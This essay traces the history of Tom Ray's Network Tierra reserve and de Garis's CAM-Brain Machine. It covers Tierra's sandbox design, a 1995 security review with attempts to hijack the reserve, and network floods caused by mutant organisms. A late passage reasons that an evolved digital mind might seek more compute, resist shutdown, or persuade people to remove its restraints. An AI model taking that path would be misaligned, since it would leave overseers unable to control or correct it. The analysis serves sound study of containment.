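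Ray meant the reserve to set off a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, which he wrote may have made living things a hundred million times more complex in three million years. If complexity had instead grown steadily through the history of life, he wrote, evolving complex software would probably be hopeless. His plan therefore assumes that such bursts are a general property of evolving systems. Life on Earth is his only example, and evolution in Tierra had so far come to standstills.

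Ray argued that evolving communities need a large space divided into partly isolated habitats, where conditions differ and sometimes change. He hoped to use the internet, which provided all of this at no cost.

He also thought computers were a better medium for evolution than living matter. He imagined a gathering of robots who have never heard of carbon-based life. One brings a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and minerals and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. The theoreticians say yes, but the engineers ask why anyone would bother when silicon is so much better. Ray agreed with the engineers. He reasoned that if evolution could make a human mind from such poor material, it should do so sooner in a medium designed for processing information. But this is an argument about speed, and a faster computer might only bring Tierra to its standstill sooner.

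Ray's example of tropical rain forests addresses the standstill more directly. Some grow on clean white sand with only air, rain and sunlight, yet contain hundreds of thousands of species. Most of those species have adapted to one another, so a living community can become far more complex than its physical environment. Tierra's parasites and hosts had also adapted to one another, but the process had stalled. Ray hoped that the network would favour the first steps towards complexity and that the organisms' effects on one another would then increase it further.

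### Following the night around the world

A volunteer would install a Tierra server, a program that simulates Tierra's virtual machine in the background using only spare processor time. In *Network Tierra*, Ray (1998) describes the version he built, which ran at low priority, like a screen saver, and slept for ten minutes whenever the user touched the keyboard or mouse. New instructions let organisms send messages to one another and send their own code to other servers. Ray and Kurt Thearling had already simulated a small version of such a network.

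The organisms would need processor time to copy themselves, and some machines would have more to spare than others. This could favour a more complicated program. For example, suppose a simple organism needs 1,000 instructions to copy itself, and a relative with extra code for finding idle machines needs 2,000. On the same machine, the simple one copies itself twice as fast. But if a busy machine gives Tierra a million instructions an hour and an idle one gives it ten million, the simple organism can make 1,000 copies an hour with the busy machine to itself, while its relative can make 5,000 with the idle one to itself.

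Ray expected most idle time to come at night, when users were asleep, so organisms might migrate around the planet every day to stay on its dark side. But some people work late and others take days off, so an organism that could sense how much idle time was available would do better than one that followed a fixed schedule. Organisms might also benefit from spreading among neighbouring machines when several were idle, instead of travelling far.

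If every organism moved to the best machine, they would not all fit, and those that did would each get very little processor time. Ray therefore expected selection to favour social behaviour, with organisms gathering in some circumstances and avoiding one another in others. He imagined that they would eventually have many cells, spread across different machines. Some cells would report on the supply of processor time, and a "central nervous system" would decide where to go.

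This reasoning has a gap, because an organism can also stay where it is. When a machine slows down, births and deaths in its soup slow down together, so a small, fast copier can survive the working day and then outbreed any slower-copying migrant. Ray eventually realised he had to create conditions that favoured migration. He added an "apocalypse" that killed every organism on a machine at random intervals, so only lineages that moved could survive for long.

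Ray gave up choosing the organisms himself, but he still controlled their environment, and by including the apocalypse he decided what kind of organism would survive without having to score them.

### The case against steering

Ray had argued that no breeder who knew only algae could imagine corn or work out how to breed it. In his 1995 proposal, he extended the argument with a story about biologists from Earth who reach another planet just as its Cambrian explosion begins. They carry a list of useful organisms, such as rice, corn and pigs, with a complete description of each. Ray doubted that the biologists could make any of these organisms appear sooner, and thought that if they intervened, they would probably hold back the growth of diversity and complexity.

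Ray (1996), in *Managing the Evolution of Complexity Increase*, concluded that people would never be able to guide the evolution of complexity by artificial selection, partly because they could not supply the selective forces it needed. Breeders can select only for what they recognise as progress. A breeder looking for kernels would have had no reason to keep an ancestor of corn that lived in the sea, because it had none.

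He also had a commercial reason. Software companies were looking for the next "killer application", a kind of program everyone would want but nobody had thought of. Ray observed that nobody would have thought of the silk moth either, but people found it and then put it to use. A programmer who writes a fitness function has to know what she wants, so Ray thought evolution should find new kinds of software by itself.

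In *Digital Evolution*, Ray (1996) called this "giving up control" and described it as a deliberate effort to let evolution work much as it had in creating life on Earth.

"Never" was too strong, because Avida's organisms became more complex when people rewarded them for arithmetic, though only in tasks that people had already thought of. The argument is also a weaker objection to de Garis's plan at ATR than it might seem, since he used evolution only to produce small circuits with known functions and left the assembly of the brain to people. Ray's argument applies best where nobody can describe the goal or the steps towards it.

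### Capturing, breeding and neutering

Ray expected useful software to come from the reserve much as crops and farm animals came from the wild. "Digital naturalists" would first observe the organisms and publish findings on their behaviour and ecology, as biologists do in tropical forests. Occasionally, someone would notice an organism doing something useful, capture a few, study them in a laboratory and breed them on a "farm", perhaps adding code written by hand or taken from other organisms. Ray expected some kinds to resist domestication, but he noted that alligators do too and people still ranch them for their hides.

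Breeders would strengthen the useful behaviour, weaken the unruly parts and neuter the organism before users received it. The wild organisms would be in the public domain, but companies could sell the domesticated ones.

Ray ruled out evolving accounting software or anything else that needs exact calculation. He thought evolution suited less precise tasks such as pattern recognition, where buyers could judge a program as an owner judges a puppy. For these tasks, he wrote, "verification of the performance should be straightforward".

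The comparison with a dog makes this sound easier than it is. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know fairly well how dogs misbehave, but they would have no such experience with a program whose ancestors survived partly by exploiting other programs.

Ray thought the most obvious products would be network agents, programs that carry out tasks across the internet independently. To speed them up, he suggested translating the neutered organisms into code that real computers could run directly, outside the virtual machine. The user's protection would then depend on the neutering, the absence of mutation and the checks on performance.

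Ray wrote only that products would "probably" need neutering, and he proposed nobody to enforce this. Since anyone could capture a wild organism, someone might translate one into ordinary machine code and leave its ability to copy itself intact. The result would be a computer virus that had escaped with a person's help. It might not evolve much further, because random changes usually break ordinary machine code.

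### Why the organisms could not leave

When Tierra ran on a single computer, its organisms had no instructions that referred to anything outside the soup. The network version gave them instructions for reaching other machines, so Ray had to show that the organisms could not use these to escape.

When an organism tries to move, the Tierra server, rather than the real network, interprets its instruction. Ray explains in *Network Tierra FAQ* that the server replaces any address an organism supplies with the closest matching address of another participating server. If a mutant supplied the address of a bank's computer, it would end up on a volunteer's machine. The server sends the organism's code to another soup over a connection that exists only between Tierra servers. Organisms can use the block of memory that a server sets aside for them, but they cannot read the disk or the rest of the memory.

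The server itself reaches a computer only if someone downloads and installs it. It does not copy itself, mutate or move from machine to machine, so it would not spread across the internet like a worm, as some people pictured Tierra doing.

Ray compared the server to a mail program. He pointed out that the people who write email are beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, but their messages do no harm in transit because the mail program only carries them. Likewise, wild organisms would produce the messages between Tierra servers, but the software that carried the messages would not evolve.

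The comparison works as long as the mail program treats a message as text. If a fault let a message run as a program, a malicious sender could do a great deal of damage. A Tierra server's task is harder because it must interpret code from strangers' computers and carry out the instructions inside the simulation. Versions already ran on Unix, VMS and Amiga machines, and Ray planned others for Macs and Windows, so programmers would have to avoid serious mistakes in each one.

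Even so, a mistake would probably not release a living organism. If a fault let an organism write outside its soup, its code would still be meaningless to the real processor. The server might well crash, leaving the organism nowhere to run. The more likely danger is that someone would use the fault to break into the machine, as people do with other network software.

Ray also worried that mutants might flood the network with messages. He planned to set hard limits on how much each organism could send and to monitor total traffic. If traffic was still too heavy, he would penalize organisms for using the network, so that those that used it less would do better. This would also discourage migration, which the reserve was supposed to reward.

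### What the security expert worried about

The computer company Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to check that the experiment was safe. Shimomura came to the first Tierra workshop in 1995. Ray's *Who* lists eleven participants, including several programmers interested in versions of Tierra for particular computers and two people from the Avida project. Eric Schmidt of Sun and Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft had each agreed to provide technical help.

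Shimomura told the workshop that security begins with deciding what a system should allow and forbid. People then have to distinguish what they think its design and code do from what it really does, which only testing can show. It is sometimes very hard to prove that a system behaves as its makers believe.

The participants all agreed that the organisms would not escape and run wild, because the virtual machines confined them securely. They called the possibility of escape the "Terminator 2 / Jurassic Park scenario".

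Their agreement deserves some weight, because the argument from the design is good. But they were judging what the design ought to do. Shimomura knew Tierra only in general terms, and most of the others wanted the project to succeed. Ray had arranged a test network for Shimomura, who did not want to run his tests during the workshop. Seven institutions had offered 130 machines in all, according to *A network experiment* (Ray, 1995). The participants aimed to make Tierra as secure as typical internet programs of the day, which was a modest standard for a containment facility.

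Shimomura saw two risks peculiar to Tierra, both of which came from people. The first was that outsiders might hijack the computing power. Tierra's virtual machine can run any kind of program, and a large network of them might amount to the biggest general-purpose computer in the world. An outsider could design an organism that did a large calculation while it competed with the others. The participants reckoned that in the worst case this would destroy the reserve's ecology, like cutting down the rain forest to plant bananas, or to plant cocaine if the calculation was meant to break secret codes.

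Ray did not think an organism could be made to carry someone else's calculation and still survive. He said domesticated organisms cannot compete in the wild, and gave the example of bananas, which die when planted in a rain forest. An organism carrying a calculation would copy itself more slowly than its rivals, so selection would eliminate either the organism or the calculation in its code. Shimomura and some other participants disagreed. They thought a talented programmer might keep such an organism going long enough to finish the calculation, and said it would be fun to try.

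Ray himself then suggested a better attack, in which someone could set up fake servers and keep flooding the reserve with new copies to replace those lost to selection. Everyone agreed that this could work but would be difficult. The participants considered building tools to detect a flood, but they expected that a single organism slipped in among the others would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to detect.

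The other risk was that Tierra could leak information about users. One instruction let an organism check how fast Tierra was running on a distant machine. Tierra slowed down when the owner was working, so its speed could reveal whether anyone was at the computer and, over time, something about their habits. The workshop's remedy was to describe both risks in the documentation and let people decide whether to take part. A technical remedy would have been awkward because the organisms were supposed to sense this variation in speed.

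By the second workshop, which Ray reported in June 1996, Manor Askenazi had taken up the challenge of hijacking the reserve. Ray (1996), in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*, writes that Askenazi rejected the flood of copies as inelegant and tried to replace the wild organisms with designed ones that would do useful work. His plan needed some of the designed organisms to sacrifice themselves for the others, but under natural conditions selection removed the self-sacrifice before the plan was complete, and he had not yet succeeded. Ray (1996), in *Simon Fraser's independent MacTierra*, recounts that Askenazi and Fraser demonstrated the experiments at the workshop on Fraser's own Macintosh version of Tierra.

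This result supports Ray's side of the argument with Shimomura, although it comes from one person's early attempts and provides little evidence about flooding. However, selection removed a built-in trait because it did not help the organisms reproduce, and would probably remove a built-in safety feature too. This is one reason to put the safeguards in software that does not evolve.

### Nervous people, and owners with other plans

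Early press reports repeated Ray's assurance that his organisms could not escape. Slack (1994), in *Revolution in A-Life Evolution*, explained that the network would be virtual so that the creatures could not "escape and devour the computers they occupy". Dibbell counted Ray among three groups of "heretics" who were creating computer viruses. Ray told Dibbell that he explained to audiences why escape was impossible. "That quiets the nervous people, but some of them continue to look nervous," he said.

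Dibbell defended the plan by pointing out that virus writers were already releasing programs into the world's computers. At least one amateur, Mark Ludwig, had published a tool that let viruses evolve to avoid detection. Dibbell argued that self-copying programs would fill this niche anyway, so people had better fill it deliberately. But Ray's organisms ran only inside Tierra servers, which made the reserve safer but left them unable to crowd out viruses on ordinary machines. This objection does not apply to Dibbell's other hope, that the reserve might produce antidotes to harmful viruses, though such antidotes would have to work outside it.

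Scholars who studied the field were more interested in how Ray talked about his organisms. Hayles was struck by his statement that artificial life introduces "the natural form and process of life into an artificial medium", which treats the code as natural and only the computer as artificial. She pointed out that the screen actually shows bar graphs of how many programs there are of each length. People then read the code and interpret the numbers as a struggle between hosts and parasites. She thought the reserve turned this story into an epic in which the creatures evolve while humans sleep, following nightfall around the world.

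Her criticism doesn't affect the containment argument, because calling a program an organism doesn't make it any more able to escape. It matters more for what Ray could ask of people. He wanted the reserve to become a permanent part of the internet if complexity began to evolve, and he compared it to rain forest reserves, which will have failed if they become pasture in five thousand years. That comparison has some force if the organisms are a form of life, but less if they are programs that people like to describe as alive, since the reserve would then be a very long calculation on other people's computers.

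The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among artificial-life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and published a book about them, *Silicon Second Nature*, in 1998. According to the University of California Press's summary, he found that they tended to see themselves as masculine gods of their creations and as "digital Darwins exploring frontiers". He argued that their programs therefore reflected common ideas about gender, kinship and race. Publishers Weekly's review adds that some of the researchers felt a mission to colonise new realms with their offspring.

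Ray read a draft of Helmreich's book and disliked it. Helmreich emphasized the word "seed", which researchers use for the program or number that starts a simulation, and traced it to old religious ideas about male creation. *Silicon Second Nature* (2001), a review of the book by a scientist who largely agrees with Ray, quotes Ray's reply that Helmreich never learned what Ray meant by the word. Ray also complained that Helmreich fitted the researchers into a political scheme and would have reached the same conclusions about anyone.

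He had a point about the seed, but the image of a frontier is harder to dismiss, because the reserve was to occupy computers that already had owners. Danny Hillis, whose company Thinking Machines had supported Ray's work, saw this as the main difficulty and told Dibbell that the challenge was "more of a political issue than a technical issue". People might not give up even idle processor time, because they would be handing over a little control of their machines to something that served only its own ends.

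Ray's server yielded the computer to its owner as soon as the owner touched a key, and anyone could shut it down at any time, which would be a local catastrophe for the organisms. But Ray was asking volunteers to keep the program running for years without knowing when, or whether, it would produce anything. They could watch the organisms on any machine in the network, though he admitted that the viewing tool showed little of what was going on. They would also have to reinstall the software after each redesign, and he expected them to tire of that.

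According to Ray, the network had about 150 machines by February 1998. They belonged to seven universities and research institutes, including ATR, so Hillis's doubts about the public remained untested.

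## What evolved in Network Tierra, and how Ray judged it

Ray and the programmer Joseph Hart used those 150 machines to test the idea behind the reserve, that a network of unequal and changeable computers would make natural selection favour more complex programs. They looked for the kind of complexity that animals have because their cells differ. *Digital-Organic Analogies* (Ray, 1998) puts the number of human cell types at several hundred or more. Every cell carries the same genome, but skin cells and liver cells use different parts of it.

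In Network Tierra, a cell is a simulated processor. An organism can have many cells, all working from one stored copy of its program. Cells that execute the same set of instructions are of the same type, and a group of them is a tissue. Ray and Hart started with an organism that had two cell types. They hoped evolution would first preserve both and then produce a third.

### Choosing a home for the daughter

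The seed organism occupies 960 bytes of memory, and its program fills 320 of them. In *The Network Ancestor*, Ray (1998) describes how the organism starts as a single cell, which divides into one cell that runs the reproduction code and another that runs the sensing code. The reproductive cell divides again, and the two resulting cells each copy half of the program into the daughter's memory.

Meanwhile the sensory cell divides three times to make eight cells, each of which reads a report on a different machine. The report gives the machine's speed and the number of organisms living there. Dividing the speed by the number of organisms gives roughly the processor time a newcomer would get. For example, a machine that runs 9,000 instructions a second for 300 organisms provides 30 for each. A slower machine that runs 4,000 for 80 organisms provides 50 for each, so it is the better choice. The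 cells compare the reports in pairs and keep the better of each pair until only one is left.

A full comparison takes about 510 instructions and copying the program takes about 1,030, so the organism has time for two comparisons while it copies its program. The second compares the best machine from the first with seven new ones. The organism considers 15 machines in all before it sends its daughter to the best one.

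Ray and Hart wrote all of this by hand, so selection only had to preserve it. Ray (1998) pointed out that he had also started the original Tierra with a program that could already copy itself. He thought it best to show that a system can support a property before asking whether the property can arise there by itself.

### Organisms that lost their senses

For more than a year, selection did not keep it. In June 1996, over 90 percent of migrating organisms vanished on the way to another machine, and the survivors evolved to stay at home. Hart solved that problem by October. In a four-day test in November, the organisms travelled but stopped comparing machines. Halfway through, they were going down the list of addresses in order, and an organism sampled at the end had only reproductive cells. In December their successors chose addresses at random.

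Ray had expected sensing to give organisms an advantage. In *Results*, Ray (1998) reports speeds collected from 148 machines over 48 hours. In 37 percent of the readings Tierra was asleep, usually because someone was using the computer, and an organism that moved to a machine where Tierra was asleep died.

Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, describes a typical organism from these failed runs, which had 256 reproductive cells, the most the system allowed, and no sensory cells. Its program was 4,352 bytes long, more than 13 times the length of the seed organism's, but each cell copied only 17 bytes, so the organism finished copying after 202 steps. The cells executed only 125 bytes of the program.

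At the end of October 1997, Ray and Hart fixed several errors in the software that supplied the reports. One error had given every organism data on the same few machines, so the organisms received no data on about 90 percent of the network. The sensory tissue had therefore used processor time while providing almost no useful information, and selection had removed it.

The tests also strained other people's networks. The seed organism could request fresh data from a distant machine when a report was too old. If a mutation broke the code that checked the report's age, the organism sent requests repeatedly, and early in some runs the number of requests grew a hundredfold or more. On Valentine's Day 1997, Ray received a complaint that Tierra was congesting the network, and he moved the tests back inside ATR. He later removed the request instruction. But when he tried the full network again in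 August, Tierra made up as much as half the traffic in and out of some sites.

Ray had foreseen floods of messages and planned limits on them, but he decided to meter the traffic between sites only after the August test. Although the organisms never left their virtual machines, they caused trouble outside them because they shared the network with everyone else.

### From two cell types to three

On 3 November 1997, Ray and Hart started the corrected version on sixty machines at ATR. For the first time, both tissues survived a long period of evolution. Earlier tests inside ATR had failed, so the tissues probably survived because of the repair, not the smaller network. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, by Ray and Hart (1999), adds that the descendants evolved various ways to find processor time. *Functional Sensory System* gives the sizes of their tissues.

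| | Seed organism | Evolved with faulty senses | Evolved with working senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell types | 2 | 1 | 2, and later 3 |
| Reproductive cells | 2 | 256 | 4 to 32 |
| Sensory cells | 8 | None | 4 to 32 |
| Migration | Daughter goes to the best of 15 machines | Daughter stays and the parent leaves at random | Varied methods of choosing |

Ray told a newspaper that he was "very excited by the results". Blakeslee reported in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that organisms were roaming 150 computers worldwide, but 150 was the size of the whole network, not of the run that had just succeeded. She also reported that genes had been duplicated in three cases, with one copy active in each tissue, and that the copies had begun to differ. Biologists regard duplication followed by divergence as an important source of complexity in living things. John Casti, editor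 of the journal that was to publish the work, told her that the relevance of digital analogies to life was controversial.

In 2000 Ray reported the third cell type, which arose when the sensory tissue split into two tissues that divided its work. Counting the types took judgement, because two cells can execute different instructions without the difference mattering. Software could do only part of the analysis, and people had to work out what each difference did.

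Ray called this the first indication that Network Tierra could produce the kind of increase behind the Cambrian explosion. It was a small step, because the seed organism's sensory cells had already done all of this work. The organism had gained a division of labour but no new ability. In his article, Ray does not say how many runs produced a third cell type, and he reports no fourth.

In *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, Ofria, Adami and colleagues used Avida, the system modelled on Tierra, to test a step that Ray and Hart had built in. They started with programs that had one thread of execution, the equivalent of one cell, and let them evolve a second. They ran each setup 200 times for about 9,000 generations. One environment rewarded only fast copying, while two others gave extra processor speed for 12 or 80 logical operations. In the richest environment,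 most populations soon began to use a second thread. The behaviour of the two threads also diverged more in the richer environments than in the simplest one.

This supports Ray's belief that a varied environment encourages cells to specialise, although in Avida the variety came from tasks that people had chosen. But extra cells can also slow evolution, since populations that could use a second thread adapted more slowly than those that could not. Their programs were 40 percent shorter because both threads used the same code, and a mutation there had to suit both uses. Neither experiment showed complexity that kept growing, and Standish found no growth at all in the single-computer Tierra he measured.

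### Why the reserve never opened

Ray and Hart wrote in *Tierra Tutorial* (July 1999) that they had not released Network Tierra to the public because network connections were too slow and they needed a way to control who joined while they were still testing. They hoped to release it by the summer of 2000 and then run experiments on thousands of machines.

The release does not seem to have happened. *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications* lists no report of it and no experiment on that scale. Two users at the participating institutions had asked Ray to take Tierra off their machines, a small sign of the reluctance Hillis predicted. Ray suspected that their load meters showed the processor as fully busy, even though Tierra gave way to their own work.

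Work on Network Tierra ended at about the time the ATR laboratories' project closed, and in the summer of 2001 Ray turned to the new genome databases. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography says he hoped they would help explain the human mind, but gives no reason for his leaving digital evolution. He more likely left because he lost the laboratory than because he had stopped believing in digital evolution, since he had written in 2000 that its possibilities deserved "a serious and sustained effort".

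### An unproven medium

In the same article, Ray wrote that people's ability to create anything as complex as the human mind was "completely unproven and absolutely uncertain". He argued that faster chips would not be enough, because intelligence depends on how computation is organised, and software improves more slowly than hardware. Evolution was the only process known to have produced such complexity, he wrote, but it had done so in carbon chemistry. He compared evolution to an artist who can paint in oils but might be unable to carve stone.

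Evolved programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. The seed organism had 320 instructions of six bits each, or 1,920 bits. The human genome has roughly three billion bases of two bits each, or about six billion bits, three million times as many as the seed organism. This comparison shows how little experience Ray had to go on, though genome length is a poor measure of complexity. He thought that digital evolution would be a spectacular success if its potential came within several orders of magnitude of life's, and would lose its appeal if it fell ten orders short. He had no evidence for either outcome. He had already acknowledged in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* that the digital medium might never support such rich evolution.

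Companies have since built capable AI another way, by training neural networks on huge amounts of human writing. This answers Ray's general doubt about intelligent software, but it doesn't show what natural selection can do inside a computer.

### Kurzweil's copied brain and the robots' flask

Ray raised the same doubts in a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that machines would soon match and then surpass human intelligence. Kurzweil expected individual computers to reach the brain's processing power by about 2020. He proposed scanning a person's brain and recreating it on a computer, connection by connection.

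In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, Ray objected that a brain is a chemical organ, which communicates through packets of neurotransmitters, hormones in the blood and a gas that spreads between cells. A metal copy of these parts might be intricate and active, but it would not work like a human brain. To carry over their functions, engineers would have to understand each one and find an equivalent, when copying was supposed to make understanding the brain unnecessary.

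Kurzweil conceded in his book that engineers would need to understand the brain's main ways of processing information, but he thought they could leave out much of a neuron's structure because it only keeps the cell alive. Ray replied that keeping the cell alive and processing information cannot be separated. A neuron's membrane both holds the cell together and carries its signals.

That example shows that some parts do both jobs, but it doesn't show that engineers would have to copy every part. Ray also assumed that Kurzweil meant a physical copy, although he admitted that the passage did not say so. His objection about materials is weaker against a software simulation. Ray and Hart write in their own tutorial that vacuum tubes and transistors are equivalent for digital evolution if they implement the same logic. But someone would still have to work out which parts of the brain's chemistry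 to simulate.

Ray's larger complaint was that Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to be human in form. He named this mistake after Turing's test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human in conversation. To argue against it, he returned to his story of the robots who are asked to build a computer from a flask of carbon compounds. This time, their engineers propose molecular switches or something like DNA. They never think of neurons, which are enormous compared with the molecules in the flask, let alone a brain that needs blood, a digestive system and an ecological community to feed it.

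Ray argued that people are equally ill-equipped to imagine what intelligence would look like in a computer. Evolution doesn't depend on preconceptions, so he proposed using it to explore the medium in his reserve. The story is a good reason to distrust designers' guesses, but it doesn't show that evolution would produce a mind there, and Ray himself considered that uncertain.

### From "alien" to "complementary"

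Ray expected any intelligence that emerged from the reserve to be fundamentally alien, but to "complement rather than duplicate our talents and abilities". In *Forget the Turing Test*, Ray (1996) had imagined a mind spread across the internet that would sense the flow of data directly and might enjoy scanning a terabyte of text for foolish predictions. He thought it would be stranger than an extraterrestrial, which would probably at least be made of carbon, and that its pleasures and pains would be "completely alien to us".

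Ray was probably right that such a mind would have different talents, but creatures with different talents can still need the same things. In 1975 he and a colleague published a paper on how a tropical vine finds a tree to climb. The vine and the tree have very different abilities, but both need light and compete for it.

A digital mind would need processors, electricity and network capacity, which belong to people who have other uses for them. The server software restricted Ray's organisms to what was left over. To be harmless without such a restriction, a digital mind would have to settle for leftovers even when it could get more. Natural selection works against this, since a lineage that obtains more processor time tends to leave more copies.

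The mind would also have to let people switch it off. Ray's "apocalypse" had favoured lineages that kept members on other machines. Simple organisms survived this way without intending to, but an intelligent descendant might do it deliberately, and people would be trying to remove something whose ancestors had long been selected for surviving removal.

If the mind's feelings were as foreign as Ray supposed, people would struggle to tell whether it met either condition. Ray had suggested judging evolved software as an owner judges a puppy. An owner can interpret a growl or a wagging tail partly because dogs and people share many pleasures and pains.

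An alien mind might have no interest in food, land or power over people, which would remove many causes of conflict, though not a dispute over computers. Ray did not make this argument. His better protections were the virtual machine and the restrictions he wanted on the devices that organisms could operate. Both would restrain a hostile mind as well as a friendly one, unless it found a flaw in them or persuaded someone to remove them.

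Ray has said little in public about the dangers of AI since then. Emerj (2013) summarises an interview in which he discussed whether it might be impossible for machines to be conscious or for people to merge with them. He said he worried that people might already be "losing our humanity". He wrote about future and synthetic minds in 2013 and 2014, but no title in his publication list, which runs to 2024, mentions a risk from AI.

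## De Garis's CAM-Brain Machine and what came of it

De Garis worked in the same department as Ray but kept the fitness function that Ray gave up. He wanted to build a brain out of thousands of small neural networks, each evolved for a job a person had chosen. He had already tried this in software with his four-legged creature, which used separate networks for walking, turning and pecking. Every network he added slowed the simulation, and his Macintosh could not practically run more than about a dozen.

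*An artificial brain* (De Garis and Korkin, 2001) traces the solution to the summer of 1992, when de Garis visited an engineer in Virginia and first heard of FPGAs, reconfigurable chips on which a genetic algorithm could try out circuits at electronic speed. Michael Korkin later built the hardware at his company, Genobyte, in Boulder, Colorado.

De Garis's first neural model was too complicated for a chip. Its growth signals moved along trails three cells wide, and he had to write rules by hand for the ways trails could collide. The two-dimensional version took 11,000 rules. In 1996 he expected a three-dimensional version to take about 150,000, and it eventually took more than 60,000. His group then designed a much simpler model, with trails one cell wide and signals of one bit instead of eight. Genobyte built this model into the CAM-Brain Machine (CAM stands for "cellular automata machine").

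### From genome to circuit

The machine evolves one network, or module, at a time in a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells. Each cell has six neighbours, one at each face. Opposite sides of the cube connect, so a branch that grows out through the top comes back in at the bottom. A string of bits, the genome, becomes a working circuit as follows:

1. The genome places the neurons. The cube has 1,152 possible sites, one for every 12 cells, and a 1 in the genome puts a neuron at a site.
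2. The neurons sprout. The genome also gives every cell six growth bits, one for each face. Where a neuron's bit is 1, the neighbouring cell becomes part of an axon, which carries signals away from the neuron. Where the bit is 0, it becomes part of a dendrite, which brings signals in.
3. The branches spread. At each tick of the clock, a blank cell joins a neighbouring branch if the branch has a 1 on the face between them. After several hundred ticks, the branches have filled the space open to them.
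4. Signals run through the circuit. A signal follows an axon until it meets a dendrite, crosses over and travels to the dendrite's neuron. There it adds one to a counter or subtracts one, depending on the sign that the genome gives to that face of the neuron. When the count passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires and the counter returns to zero.
5. The machine scores the circuit's output against a target that a person has set.
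6. The genomes with the best scores breed, and the cycle starts again.

For example, if a neuron receives two positive signals, then a negative one, then two more positive ones, its counter goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and it fires at 3. The rule is simple, but a module can contain about a thousand neurons with tangled branches. Where branches of a dendrite join, two signals that arrive together cancel out.

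The growth rules account for every bit of the genome. Six growth bits for each of the 13,824 cells come to 82,944 bits. Each of the 1,152 neuron sites needs one bit for whether a neuron is there and six for the signs of its faces, which adds 8,064 bits. The total is 91,008 bits, the length that de Garis and colleagues give.

Scoring takes an extra step because the output is a string of 0s and 1s, while a motor needs a smoothly varying signal. The machine replaces each 1 with a short pulse of fixed shape and adds overlapping pulses together. For example, if the pulse has heights 1, 4, 9, 5 and −2, two 1s in a row produce the curve 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2. If the target is 1, 5, 12, 12, 3, 0, the curve misses by 1, 2 and 2 at three points, for a total error of 5. Circuits with smaller errors score better.

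An ordinary PC attached to the machine picks the best genomes. The machine then mixes and mutates them in its own circuits, taking nanoseconds for each offspring.

### Eleven thousand trials a second

The machine is fast because it updates all the cells of a module at once. It has 72 FPGAs, each handling 192 cells.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in a module | 72 chips × 192 cells | 13,824 |
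| Cell updates per second | 13,824 × 11 million clock ticks | 152 billion |
| Cell updates to test one circuit | 13,824 × 1,000 ticks | 13.8 million |
| Circuits tested per second | 152 billion ÷ 13.8 million | 11,000 |
| Time for a run of 60,000 circuits | 60,000 ÷ 11,000 | 5.5 seconds |

De Garis usually said that the machine evolved a module in about a second. That is right for 10,000 circuits, such as a population of 100 over 100 generations, but the largest runs his group had in mind would take more than five times as long. The machine was still much faster than the CAM-8, a cellular automata machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the group had used before. The CAM-8 updated 200 million cells a second and needed up to 69 minutes for the largest runs.

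The finished modules went into memory, which had room for 32,768 of them in the original design. Each module had 1,152 neurons, so a full memory held 37.7 million, which the group rounded to 40 million. A later version had room for nearly twice as many modules and about 75 million neurons.

To run a whole brain, the machine would load each module into the cube in turn, run it for 96 ticks, save its output for other modules to use and load the next. At 9.42 million ticks a second, the middle of the machine's three speeds, each of 32,768 modules would get only three turns a second. In the larger version, each would get about one and a half. De Garis and colleagues had written that controlling a robot in real time would take 10 to 20 turns a second. At that rate, the machine could run a brain of only about 5,000 to 10,000 modules. They also expected some signals to pass through 20 or more modules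 in succession. At three turns a second, that could take nearly seven seconds, unless the machine happened to run the modules in that order.

### What people decided

Evolution produced only the inside of each module. De Garis's plan accepted a loss of understanding of that part, but people still directed the rest of the design. An "evolutionary engineer", in de Garis's term, chose each module's task, inputs and desired output. "Brain architects" decided which modules the brain needed and how to connect them, using ordinary software for drawing circuit diagrams. They might specify, for instance, that the second output of module 3102 went to the 134th input of module 63195.

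It also required a lot of human work. De Garis and colleagues estimated that an engineer would need half an hour to think up a module's task, score and connections. At that rate, 32,000 modules would take 16,000 hours, or two years' work for four people. De Garis and Korkin later allowed 16 people for 64,000 modules over the same two years, which is twice the working time per module. Even that leaves little time for dealing with modules that fail to evolve, or for finding out why modules that work separately do not work together.

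### What single modules could do

Before the machine was ready, the group evolved modules in software to see what the one-bit model could manage.

| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Fire when exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 output bits correct after about 20 generations |
| Stay off for 30 ticks, on for 20 and off for 20 | Perfect after about 150 generations, and later after about 50 |
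| Switch between off and on four times over 110 ticks | 95.7 percent of the possible score after about 100 generations |
| Fire often, but rarely when a control input is on | 42 more 1s in 90 ticks with the control off |
| Tell a signal that repeats every 6 ticks from one that repeats every 10 | 48 more 1s in 90 ticks for the faster signal |
| Respond to a line moving down a grid of 12 × 12 inputs | 35 more 1s in 90 ticks than for random dots |

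These are respectable results for a model the group had simplified so drastically. In the first test, 15 of the 16 wrong bits occurred only because a signal took time to reach the output. But the tasks were small, and a few logic gates could perform the first.

De Garis and colleagues were proudest of the line detector. They named it after David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines at particular angles. "Of course, we have no idea how the circuit does what it does," they wrote. It is also not quite clear what the circuit did, because they compared the moving line only with random dots, never with a line at another angle or one moving upwards. A circuit that responded to any orderly movement could have scored just as well.

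Modules did worse when the output had to follow an arbitrary curve. De Garis and Korkin show one whose output stays close to the target curve for a while and then drifts away. Their solution was to divide a long movement into slices and give each slice its own module. The robot they planned had 23 motors, and a module usually had one output, so a hundred behaviours would need 2,300 curves. If each curve took ten slices, movement alone would take 23,000 modules. De Garis and colleagues had expected movement to need only a very small share of the total.

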